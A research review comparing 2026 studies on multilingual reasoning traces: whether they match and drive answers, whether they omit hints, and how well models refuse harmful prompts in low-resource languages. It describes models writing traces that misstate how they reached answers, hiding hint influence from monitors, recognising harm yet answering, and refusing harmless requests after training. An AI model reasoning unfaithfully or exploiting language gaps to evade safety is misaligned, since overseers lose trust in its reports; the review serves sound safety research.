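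They matched each step with the most similar step in the other trace and scored the similarity on a scale where 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is typical of a sentence and its translation. The average similarity ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and test. Average scores for the order of the steps ranged from 0.31 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

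For example, an English and a Spanish trace both conclude that wearing sandals in snow is unsafe. The English trace considers whether thick socks would help, while the Spanish one compares sandals with winter boots. Their step similarity is only 0.34, but their whole-text similarity is 0.88.

Much of this variation has nothing to do with language, because rewording a question in English also changes the reasoning a lot. As a control, Sun and colleagues reworded English questions in English and compared the resulting traces for two of the models. Step similarity averaged 0.59 to 0.70 between two English traces, and 0.51 to 0.58 between English and another language. The English pair was more similar for 272 of 337 questions, so changing the language does make the reasoning differ more.

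Whole-text similarity, which Faisal and colleagues use in their reward, is a poor measure of whether two traces contain similar reasoning. Bilingual raters compared 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of traces from Claude Opus 4.6. Their judgments had correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 with step similarity, but −0.07 and 0.03 with whole-text similarity.

This also complicates Ki and colleagues' result for semantic similarity, which they measured with the embedding model LaBSE. Sun and colleagues point out that LaBSE reads only 256 tokens, and they found its scores for whole traces uninformative. The AIME traces average 275 steps, so if Ki and colleagues embedded each trace in one piece, they compared little more than the openings. In that case, a better measure of similarity to English might have improved selection.

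### Mistakes shared between languages

Answers in two languages can also match and still be wrong. Among 11,401 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, 225 shared a mistake. Their steps were less similar than those of correct pairs (median 0.51 versus 0.57), but most of that difference disappears among questions of similar difficulty. Reviewing the least similar quarter of the pairs would find 44% of the shared mistakes, compared with 25% for a random quarter. Sun and colleagues recommend the similarity score for choosing what people review, but warn against training on it, because training can make traces agree without improving the reasoning.

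Some answers are marked wrong in every language. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both said in all seven languages that Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is not a European political agency, but the test's answer is that it is. Claude's traces had a step similarity of 0.76, well above its average of 0.60 for correct answers on the same test, because in every language it took "European political agency" to mean an EU or pan-European body. That reading is defensible, so the test may be at fault. But if the models' answer is wrong, comparing languages would not reveal the error.

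In other cases the English answer is wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked whether a lifeboat could rescue people in the "Hooke Sea". In English, Arabic and Vietnamese it answered yes, treating the sea as an ordinary one. In Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Chinese it answered no, which is the test's answer, because it treated the sea as fictional. A reward for resembling the English response would favour the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' reward avoids this by using only correct English traces and giving no credit for wrong answers, but it needs questions with known answers. Faisal and colleagues removed badly formatted English references but describe no check for wrong ones.

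## Whether the written reasoning supports and drives the answer

A Korean reasoning trace can resemble a correct English one without supporting the answer the model gives. The model may also have reached that answer without using the trace. Reading the steps can reveal the first problem, but detecting the second usually requires an experiment.

### Steps that point to a different answer

Ovalle and colleagues checked about 67,000 responses to multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, mostly on factual subjects such as history, geography and government. Six Llama and Qwen models answered in six languages, and Command-R+ translated the responses into English where necessary. The researchers then removed the final answers and had Llama-4-Scout judge which option, if any, the remaining steps led to.

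A mismatch means the steps lead to a different option or to none. For Qwen3-32B, the mismatch rate, averaged over the six models, is 2.2% in English and 9.8% in Korean.

| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 3.1% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 4.9% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 6.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
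| Korean | 10.9% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that mismatches are at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones, but their results are weak evidence about the effect of script. Ukrainian uses Cyrillic, yet Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate is 2.3% in both Ukrainian and Spanish, and Llama-4-Scout's is slightly lower in Ukrainian. The only Latin-script languages tested are English and Spanish, both of which have a great deal of text. Without Korean, the ratio falls to 1.8.

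The Korean figure looks suspicious. On correct answers in world history, the Korean mismatch rate is between 44% and 51%, while no other language reaches 2%. In most other subjects, the Korean rate is in the low single digits. World history makes up about an eighth of the questions, which is enough to account for most of the Korean mismatches on correct answers. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, but a fault in the data could produce it, for example if the evaluator and the model were given the answer options in different orders.

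In the other five languages, the mismatch rates for right answers are almost the same, and nearly all the difference is in the wrong answers. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign. From Qwen3-32B's rates, about 82% of its mismatched Hindi answers are wrong, compared with 21% of all its Hindi answers. But checking for mismatches would catch only 17% of the wrong answers, because most wrong answers follow from the steps.

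The evaluator also labelled errors in the traces. Ambiguous facts made up 24% of these errors, unsupported claims 23%, and illogical leaps 18%. In one Korean trace, Llama 3.3 estimates the share of the world's population living in poorer countries as "40% or 55%", then writes that it needs more data. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the evaluator found unsupported claims in 27% of Ukrainian and Korean responses and 18% of those in the other four languages. The training data for a mathematics process reward model probably contains few errors of this kind.

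The evaluator is a weakness of the study. Ovalle and colleagues compared its choices with those of human annotators on only 24 traces, and it agreed on 15 (kappa 0.53). Those traces may have been unusually hard, since the evaluator recovered the model's own answer from about 97% of the English traces. Still, one of the paper's examples of a mismatch looks like the evaluator's mistake. A Ukrainian trace rejects option A (Africa has the lowest economic growth) and accepts option D (its growth is steady), but the evaluator labeled the trace as supporting A.

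Translation could also create mismatches, but only in languages other than English. A Spanish speaker found translation errors in 2 of 30 Spanish traces. The paper describes no such check for Korean, Hindi, Arabic or Ukrainian.

### Altering a finished trace

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models use their written reasoning when they answer. As in their experiment on exchanging traces, they made models reason in the language of each MGSM question. They then altered the traces in two separate tests, removing one of three equal parts in the first and changing a number in the last sentence in the second. For example, the last line of the egg solution might become 31 × 2 = 64, and a model that then answers 64 has used that line.

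The table shows how often models repeated the wrong number.

| Model | English | Ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 46% to 71% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 28% to 63% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 40% to 61% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 33% to 65% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 7% to 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% to 20% |

Only R1-Qwen-32B shows a large gap between English and every other language, although Zhao and colleagues describe the English figures as consistently lower. R1-Llama-8B repeats the number about as often in English as in other languages, and R1-Llama-70B repeats it least in Chinese.

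When the last third of the trace is removed, R1-Qwen-32B loses 27% of its accuracy in English and between 16% and 43% in nine of the other languages, so the English loss is not unusual. In Telugu, accuracy rises by 22 points, perhaps because the end of a Telugu trace often hurts accuracy more than it helps. The conclusion that models rely more on their reasoning outside English therefore depends mainly on the wrong-number test.

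Copying could also explain that test's findings. The last sentence of the reasoning usually states the result, so a model can copy the number from it without following any of the steps. R1-Qwen-32B may copy less in English because it is better at detecting arithmetic mistakes in that language. Researchers could distinguish copying from reasoning by changing an early number, such as the 36 in the first egg step, and letting the model write the rest.

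The Qwen3 models rarely repeat the wrong number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models saw the test questions in training. But removing the last third of the trace cuts Qwen3-14B's English accuracy by 79%, which is hard to explain if it had memorised the answers. The model may be taking its answer from an earlier line of the trace.

### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer. Models recall fewer facts in languages with little text, so they should rely more on reasoning for factual questions in those languages. They have to work out mathematics answers in any language, so their reliance on reasoning should depend less on the language for those questions.

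They tested this on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Half of the eight subjects depend mainly on knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half on reasoning, mostly mathematics and logic. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse. The researchers then altered each trace in four ways:

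- keeping only the first third
- replacing every character with a dot
- replacing one word with its opposite
- paraphrasing the first three quarters and letting the model finish

After each change they calculated how probable the model's original answer still was. Their main measure of reliance is

reliance = log z − log z′

where z is the probability of the answer after the original trace and z′ its probability after the altered one. If the probability stays at 0.9, reliance is 0. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, reliance is 1.1.

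They then fitted a regression to see how average reliance changes with the amount of text in a language:

reliance = α + γ + β × log₁₀(tokens)

Here α is a constant for each model, γ is a constant for each subject, and tokens is the amount of text in the language in CulturaX, a large web collection. The slope β is the change in reliance for each tenfold increase in text, so a negative slope means more reliance in languages with less text.

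| Change to the trace | Slope, knowledge | Slope, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Dots | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| One wrong word | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, answers rely significantly more on the written reasoning in languages with less text. This holds for every change made to the reasoning except keeping only its first third. On reasoning questions, reliance doesn't rise significantly under any of the changes. English has nearly eight orders of magnitude more text than Yoruba, so a slope of −0.16 per order of magnitude predicts a difference in reliance of about 1.3. The observed difference is 1.2, so one wrong word typically divides the probability of a Yoruba answer by a factor about three times as large as for an English answer.

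Languages differ mostly in how many answers depend on the reasoning, not in how strongly each one does. One wrong word in the reasoning made 4% of English answers to knowledge questions less likely, compared with 35% of Yoruba answers. However, the researchers count any drop in probability of more than about 1%, such as from 0.90 to 0.89, so most of these answers may not have changed.

A wrong word also lowers an answer's probability less when that probability is already close to 1. If the word cuts the odds of the original answer to a third, a probability of 0.999 falls to 0.997, which is too small a drop to count, but a probability of 0.93 falls to 0.82, which is large enough. About 93% of the English answers had probabilities above 0.99, compared with 63% of the Yoruba ones. Controlling for confidence leaves the slope for knowledge questions almost unchanged, at −0.14, but the paper reports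 no such control for the 4% and 35%.

Counting changed answers avoids the 1% threshold and still shows a difference between English and Yoruba. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered in a usable form in both languages. On knowledge questions, the wrong word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

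### Missing answers in Yoruba

The models often failed to produce reasoning and an answer. The share of usable responses was 97% in English, 60% in Swahili and 35% in Yoruba. In Yoruba it was 69% for Qwen but 4% for Aya, or about 50 responses. The regression gives each model equal weight, so Aya's 50 responses count as much as Qwen's 900 or so. The results might also have been different for the missing responses.

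Resck and colleagues repeated the one-word test on more restricted data.

| Data | Slope, knowledge | Slope, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All usable responses | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Right answers only | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Edits that changed only one word | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| At least 30 responses per model, subject and language | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The knowledge slope is negative in every row, though it isn't significant for right answers alone. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is no longer significant in the last three rows.

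The edits were less reliable in some languages. Qwen2.5-14B, the model used to insert wrong words, changed a single word as instructed in 67% of its English edits but only about half of its Swahili edits. At least a tenth of its Swahili edits rewrote or removed most of the trace, and larger edits should affect the answer more. Controlling for edit size halves the knowledge slope, to −0.08. The test that replaces the trace with dots needs no editing model, but its knowledge slope shrinks from −0.15 to −0.01 when only Gemma and Qwen are included.

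The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Most of the variation in the amount of available text also comes from two of the eight languages, Swahili and Yoruba, which differ from the others in other ways too.

### Confidence between languages and within them

If models rely on reasoning when they lack the answer, they should rely on it more when they are less confident. In the one-word test on knowledge questions, answers in the same language don't show this pattern, with a correlation of −0.01 between confidence and reliance. Comparisons between languages do seem to show it, as average confidence and average reliance have a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages.

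This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. The invented counts below show how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of answers that rely on the reasoning.

| | Confident answers | Less confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 75 (4%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Yoruba | 14 of 40 (35%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Both languages | 17 of 115 (15%) | 22 of 85 (26%) |

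In either language, confidence makes no difference to how often the model uses its reasoning to answer. Less confident answers seem to rely on reasoning more often in the combined row only because more of them are in Yoruba.

Resck and colleagues argue that a general lack of knowledge in a language would produce this pattern. That would explain the difference between languages, but their hypothesis also concerns whether a model can recall a particular fact. A model presumably knows some facts in Yoruba and not others, so its reliance on the written reasoning should also vary from question to question.

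The measure of confidence may hide that variation. It is the probability of the answer after the model has reasoned, which can be high even when the model could not have answered correctly without reasoning. A better test would record the model's answer before it reasons, then check whether the model relies more on its reasoning for questions it initially got wrong.

The strongest models may not lack this knowledge. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answer questions about Britain and the United States nearly as well in four Nigerian languages, including Yoruba, as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lose about two thirds of their accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, the stronger models should rely on their reasoning about as little in Yoruba as in English when they answer these questions. Questions about Nigeria would be different, because the models miss those facts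 in English too.

### The disagreement about mathematics

Zhao and colleagues report that on mathematics problems, models rely more on their written reasoning outside English, while Resck and colleagues find that on reasoning questions, reliance does not generally increase as text becomes scarcer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a regression on the amount of text would mostly miss a gap between English and all other languages. R1-Qwen-32B shows such a gap rather than a steady rise as text becomes scarcer. It repeats the wrong number in 59% of Chinese cases and 40% of Telugu ones, although Chinese has far more text.

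The tests also change different things. Zhao and colleagues alter the number the model is about to give as its answer. Resck and colleagues replace a word with its opposite, which in a mathematics solution may leave every equation intact. If "5 eggs are left over" replaced "5 eggs break", a model could still calculate 36 − 5 = 31. The models and questions differ too, since Zhao and colleagues used open-ended questions and reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. Running both changes on the same models and problems would show which difference matters, but neither study did this.

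### Relying on reasoning that is wrong

A model that uses the faulty 29 to reach 58 passes a test of reliance. In Resck and colleagues' experiment, only 31% of the usable Yoruba answers were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Greater reliance on the written reasoning in Yoruba therefore does not show that the reasoning is better in that language.

Likewise, better step labels in Yoruba could make the written reasoning more accurate without making the model depend on it.

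### Hints that the model does not mention

A trace can drive the answer and still leave out something important. Researchers usually test for this with hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first let a model answer a multiple-choice question, then added a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a different, randomly chosen option. Other hints were in the question's metadata or marked the suggested option with black squares. Under the usual test, the model's reasoning is unfaithful if it switches to the suggested option without mentioning the hint.

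When three small models switched answers, at least 80% of their traces were unfaithful by that standard. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many were merely incomplete. Some passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, one test replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer depended on it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

They also sampled each answer many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

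faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled traces that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 reached almost 0.9 with 16 traces, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. More samples hardly helped with the other two kinds of hint.

The result for Gemma is less reassuring for someone who reads only one trace. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it, but a single trace omits it 87% of the time.

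Hint tests in languages other than English are rare. According to Resck and colleagues, a study of several languages by Onyame and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all traces did not mention adversarial hints. This is compatible with answers relying more on the trace outside English. For example, a hint could lead the model to add a false step to a Thai trace, and that step could then determine the answer. Changing the step would show that the model used it, but would not reveal where it came from.

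In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for omissions without using hints. They gave models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, and made some unsolvable by removing or contradicting a necessary fact, such as the number of broken eggs. They used a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the problem was solvable, then measured how often this prediction agreed with what the model wrote.

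| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 61.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.2% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 52.9% | 49.8% |

Agreement was slightly higher outside English for Gemma and Qwen, and lower for Llama. The prompt affected agreement far more than the language did. On unsolvable English problems, telling Gemma that it could call a problem unsolvable raised agreement from 27% to 76%. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether a problem was actually solvable, so it shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model used it.

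### Reading traces to monitor a model

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models that make a mistake and then silently correct it, as if the egg solution said 36 − 5 = 29 but continued with 31 × 2 = 62. Anyone who can read the trace can find this kind of problem, but others leave no sign in the text. The paper also describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size, but said it had added the digits and carried the one. Researchers could find this mismatch only by examining the model's internal activity.

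Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model's written reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages, because models rely on that reasoning more often in those languages. This monitoring is useful only if the monitor can judge the reasoning. Language-model judges often give inconsistent judgments across languages, and a company may have no one who reads a language such as Yoruba. Translating the trace into English makes it readable, but a translation error can make sound reasoning look inconsistent or hide a mistake.

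The model's English reasoning for the same question is also no substitute for its reasoning in the user's language. Sun and colleagues found that correct traces in different languages are least similar at the step that states their shared answer, and that they differ more on harder questions. They did not test whether models used the traces, but their results show that a monitor reading the English trace may see a different argument from the one a Hindi user receives.

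Many developers already depend on traces being accurate. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting how the model reached its answer. They recommend testing whether it does and reporting the results. Developers of a multilingual model would need to run these tests in every language they monitor, because results in English may not hold in others. R1-Qwen-32B, for example, repeats a wrong number from the last sentence of its trace 12% of the time in English and 61% of the time in Thai.

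## Safety behaviour in low-resource languages

Developers also rely on mostly English supervision to teach models which requests to refuse. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that language models are less likely to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages. A model may misunderstand such a request, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. These two failures need different training, but the refusal rate alone does not distinguish them.

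### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, using Google Translate for every language except English. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal. The paper defines low-resource languages as those that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. The ones it tested were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

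On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones, and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The table shows refusal rates for harmful prompts in six of the languages, with rates for harmless prompts in brackets.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
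| Hindi | 66.3% (3.4%) | 92.7% (1.4%) | 67.0% (1.2%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

How far refusal rates fall depends heavily on the model. Gemma's refusal rate is 12 points lower in Swahili than in English, while Qwen's is 67 points lower. Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals in Yoruba depend little on whether the prompt is harmful. In Amharic, it refuses harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

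A model with a low refusal rate may still give useless answers to some of the prompts it doesn't refuse. Qwen did not refuse 95.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, but that figure includes an unknown number of useless answers because the judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. Each language had only 14 prompts, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts. Faruna also reports that no category of harm was more robust than the others, but each of the four categories had only three or four prompts per language.

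The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the prompts differed in framing as well as language. The English prompts were direct requests, while the others placed the request in a culturally familiar setting. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing but gives no refusal rate for the same framings in English.

The grader is a bigger problem because it searched each response for English phrases such as "cannot assist" and treated any response shorter than 20 words as a probable refusal. A refusal of 20 words or more written entirely in Yoruba would count as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this flaw, which could account for much of the gap.

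The benchmark's summary measure also contains a mistake. Faruna defines the share of English refusals lost in a language as

drift = 1 − R / R_English

where R is the refusal rate. For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is simply 0.90 − 0.35. The other three values have the same error.

### Measuring whether a model registers harm

Aziz and colleagues looked inside the models to find out whether they register the harm in low-resource prompts. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and each prompt gets a score for how far its activations lie along it:

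v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here μ is an average activation, h(x) is the activation for prompt x, and s(x) is the prompt's harmfulness score. Removing this direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen and cut them to below 15% in the other two models. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal rather than just correlating with it.

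They then scored prompts in the other languages and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models usually refuse. Reward models can fail in the same way, ranking answers correctly in two languages but giving higher scores overall in one than in the other.

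The choice of prompts may have inflated the AUC. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The two groups also differ in topic and style, so a model could separate them partly by those differences rather than by harm.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using harmful questions that native speakers had corrected after machine translation. For each language they calculated the difference between average activations for harmful and safe prompts, then measured how much of the English difference was present:

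retained = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is a difference between two averages. The result is 100% if harmful prompts shift the activations as far along the English direction as they do in English, 0% if they cause no shift along that direction, and negative if they shift the activations the opposite way.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
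| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Llama in Swahili retains more than 10%. Native speakers also rewrote the questions to sound natural in their own communities, but this changed the retained share by at most about 3 points. Stiff translation is therefore not the main cause of the weak link to English.

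### How far the two findings conflict

The two papers measure different things, and they can both be right about the same model. Suppose English prompts have an average harmfulness score of 0 when safe and 10 when harmful, and the model refuses anything above 5. In Amharic the averages are 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. The retained share is only 10%, but the AUC is 0.96, meaning that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random safe one 96% of the time. The model would refuse almost nothing in Amharic, even though its activations contain the information needed to tell most harmful prompts from safe ones.

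Oppong and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that the models represent the concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. Aziz and colleagues likewise conclude that the models they studied have low refusal rates more because they fail to act on a representation of harm than because they lack one.

The negative values are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. For Llama in Amharic, −7.4% means that harmful prompts lie slightly further towards the safe side than safe prompts do, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found an AUC well above 0.5 for the same model and language, but they used a different layer and a direction averaged over ten languages, either of which could contribute to the discrepancy.

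Another likely cause is the choice of safe prompts. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel sentences, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. None of the non-English safe prompts were translations of the English ones, so the measured differences include differences between datasets, which vary by language.

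A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the English difference has a part due to harm, with length 1, and a part due to the datasets, with length 3, at right angles. A language that shared all of the harm part but none of the dataset part would retain 1/(1² + 3²), or 10%. The same problem could explain why the differences for literal and localised questions are almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, since both were calculated from the same safe prompts and share whatever those prompts contribute.

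The papers have two models and two languages in common, and their results for these four cases are roughly compatible. Llama in Swahili has by far the largest retained share and also the highest refusal rate, at 38.6%. Qwen refuses 22.9% in Swahili, and both models refuse less than 10% in Amharic. Four cases are too few to establish a relationship.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with one of the standard refusals on a list. The average was about 1%, which they treat as evidence that the models almost never refuse. This is probably too pessimistic, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. They give no figure for English prompts, so it is unclear whether 1% is unusually low.

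### Strengthening the signal

Aziz and colleagues tested their explanation by changing activations as the models answered. A small classifier, trained on the high-resource languages and adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, decided whether each prompt was harmful. The researchers added the harmfulness direction to the activations for prompts classified as harmful and removed it for the rest. Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

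Without any examples in the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse, narrowing the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from 26.6 to 19.0 points. A safety signal learned from high-resource languages therefore transfers, but its threshold may need adjusting in each new language.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier missed the harm. In Qwen, 68% occurred after the classifier had caught the harm and the researchers had added the direction. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused.

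Qwen may be unable to write a refusal in Amharic. Native speakers who read its output for Oppong and colleagues found severely corrupted script and switches into Chinese and Japanese. A better representation of harm, or a stronger link between that representation and refusal, would not fix this problem.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they are harmful. Native speakers could write such pairs in Amharic, for example a question about protecting one's own bank account and one about getting into someone else's. Researchers would calculate both the AUC and the retained share from the same activations, and have the model translate each prompt into English to check that it understood the prompt.

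| Translates the prompts correctly | Activations separate the pairs | Likely cause of a missing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model registers the harm but does not act on it |
| Yes | No | The model understands the words but does not represent the harm |
| No | No | The model does not understand the request |

The answer could well differ between languages. Fitting a separate direction on the Amharic prompts would also help. If that direction separated the pairs and the English one did not, the model would represent harm in Amharic, but in a form unconnected to its English safety training.

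### Answers that ignore a safe thought

Reasoning models make some of these failures visible because they can write that a request is dangerous and then answer it. *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, which often reason in English. The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in several languages, and used GPT-4o to classify which answers were unsafe.

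They first tested whether worse reasoning caused the unsafe answers. For each prompt in six languages, including Korean, Nepali and Bengali, they replaced the model's reasoning trace with the one it wrote for the English version. The average rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma. In Zhao and colleagues' similar experiment on mathematics, swapping Telugu and Chinese traces changed accuracy by about 50 points. For safety, the language of the prompt apparently still affects the answer after the model has finished reasoning.

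The researchers then counted how often a safe thought preceded an unsafe answer. All figures are percentages of the 315 prompts.

| Language | Qwen3: all unsafe answers | Qwen3: unsafe after a safe thought | Gemma 4: all unsafe answers | Gemma 4: unsafe after a safe thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 14.9% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Bengali | 15.9% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
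| Nepali | 27.6% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Ignored warnings are more common outside English, but their share of unsafe answers varies by model. In the last three languages, they account for half or more of Gemma's unsafe answers but only a quarter to a third of Qwen's. Most of Qwen's unsafe answers followed thoughts that did not count as safe either, so getting Qwen to follow its thoughts more closely would not be enough to make the answers safe.

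This matters for step supervision because a reward model trained on English step labels might give a high score to an English thought that correctly identifies a danger, even if the Bengali answer ignores it. In that case, the high reasoning score is weak evidence that the user is safe.

### Rewarding agreement between thought and answer

Zhang and colleagues' remedy rewards a model when its thought and answer agree. GPT-4o-mini classifies each as safe, unsafe or invalid. The reward is 1 if both are safe or both are unsafe, and 0 otherwise, so a harmful answer that follows a harmful thought gets the full reward. They trained with GRPO on 700 harmful prompts in each of six languages, without human-written responses.

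The training changed only a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues looked for units in the attention layers that strongly affect the answer when the model thinks first but not when thinking is switched off. Disabling these units raised Qwen's rate of unsafe answers from 15.5% to 31.1%, while disabling the same number of random units raised it only to 15.9%.

As a control, they also trained models by updating random units instead. The two versions differ on XSTest, an English set of harmful requests and harmless ones that can look harmful.

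| Model and training | Unsafe answers, MultiJail | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmful requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 15.5% | 4.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3, random units | 1.9% | 52.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3, selected units | 1.6% | 6.4% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 4, before training | 7.9% | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, random units | 1.9% | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 4, selected units | 1.7% | 4.8% | 89.0% |

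On MultiJail alone, updating random units looks almost as good as updating the selected ones. On XSTest, however, the random-unit models refused about half of the harmless requests, which partly explains their MultiJail results. A safety result in any language therefore means little without a matching test on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues report only one XSTest figure per model, so their results do not show how often the trained models refuse harmless requests in Bengali or Nepali.

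Agreement between thoughts and answers can't fully explain the improvement. Safe thoughts preceded unsafe answers on about 4% of Qwen's prompts, averaged over seven languages, but its rate of unsafe answers fell by 14 percentage points. It is more likely that training taught Qwen to refuse more often. All the training prompts were harmful, and Qwen's thoughts and answers were usually safe from the start, so most rewarded responses would have been refusals. A control that rewarded safe answers without comparing them with the thoughts would show whether the comparison adds anything.

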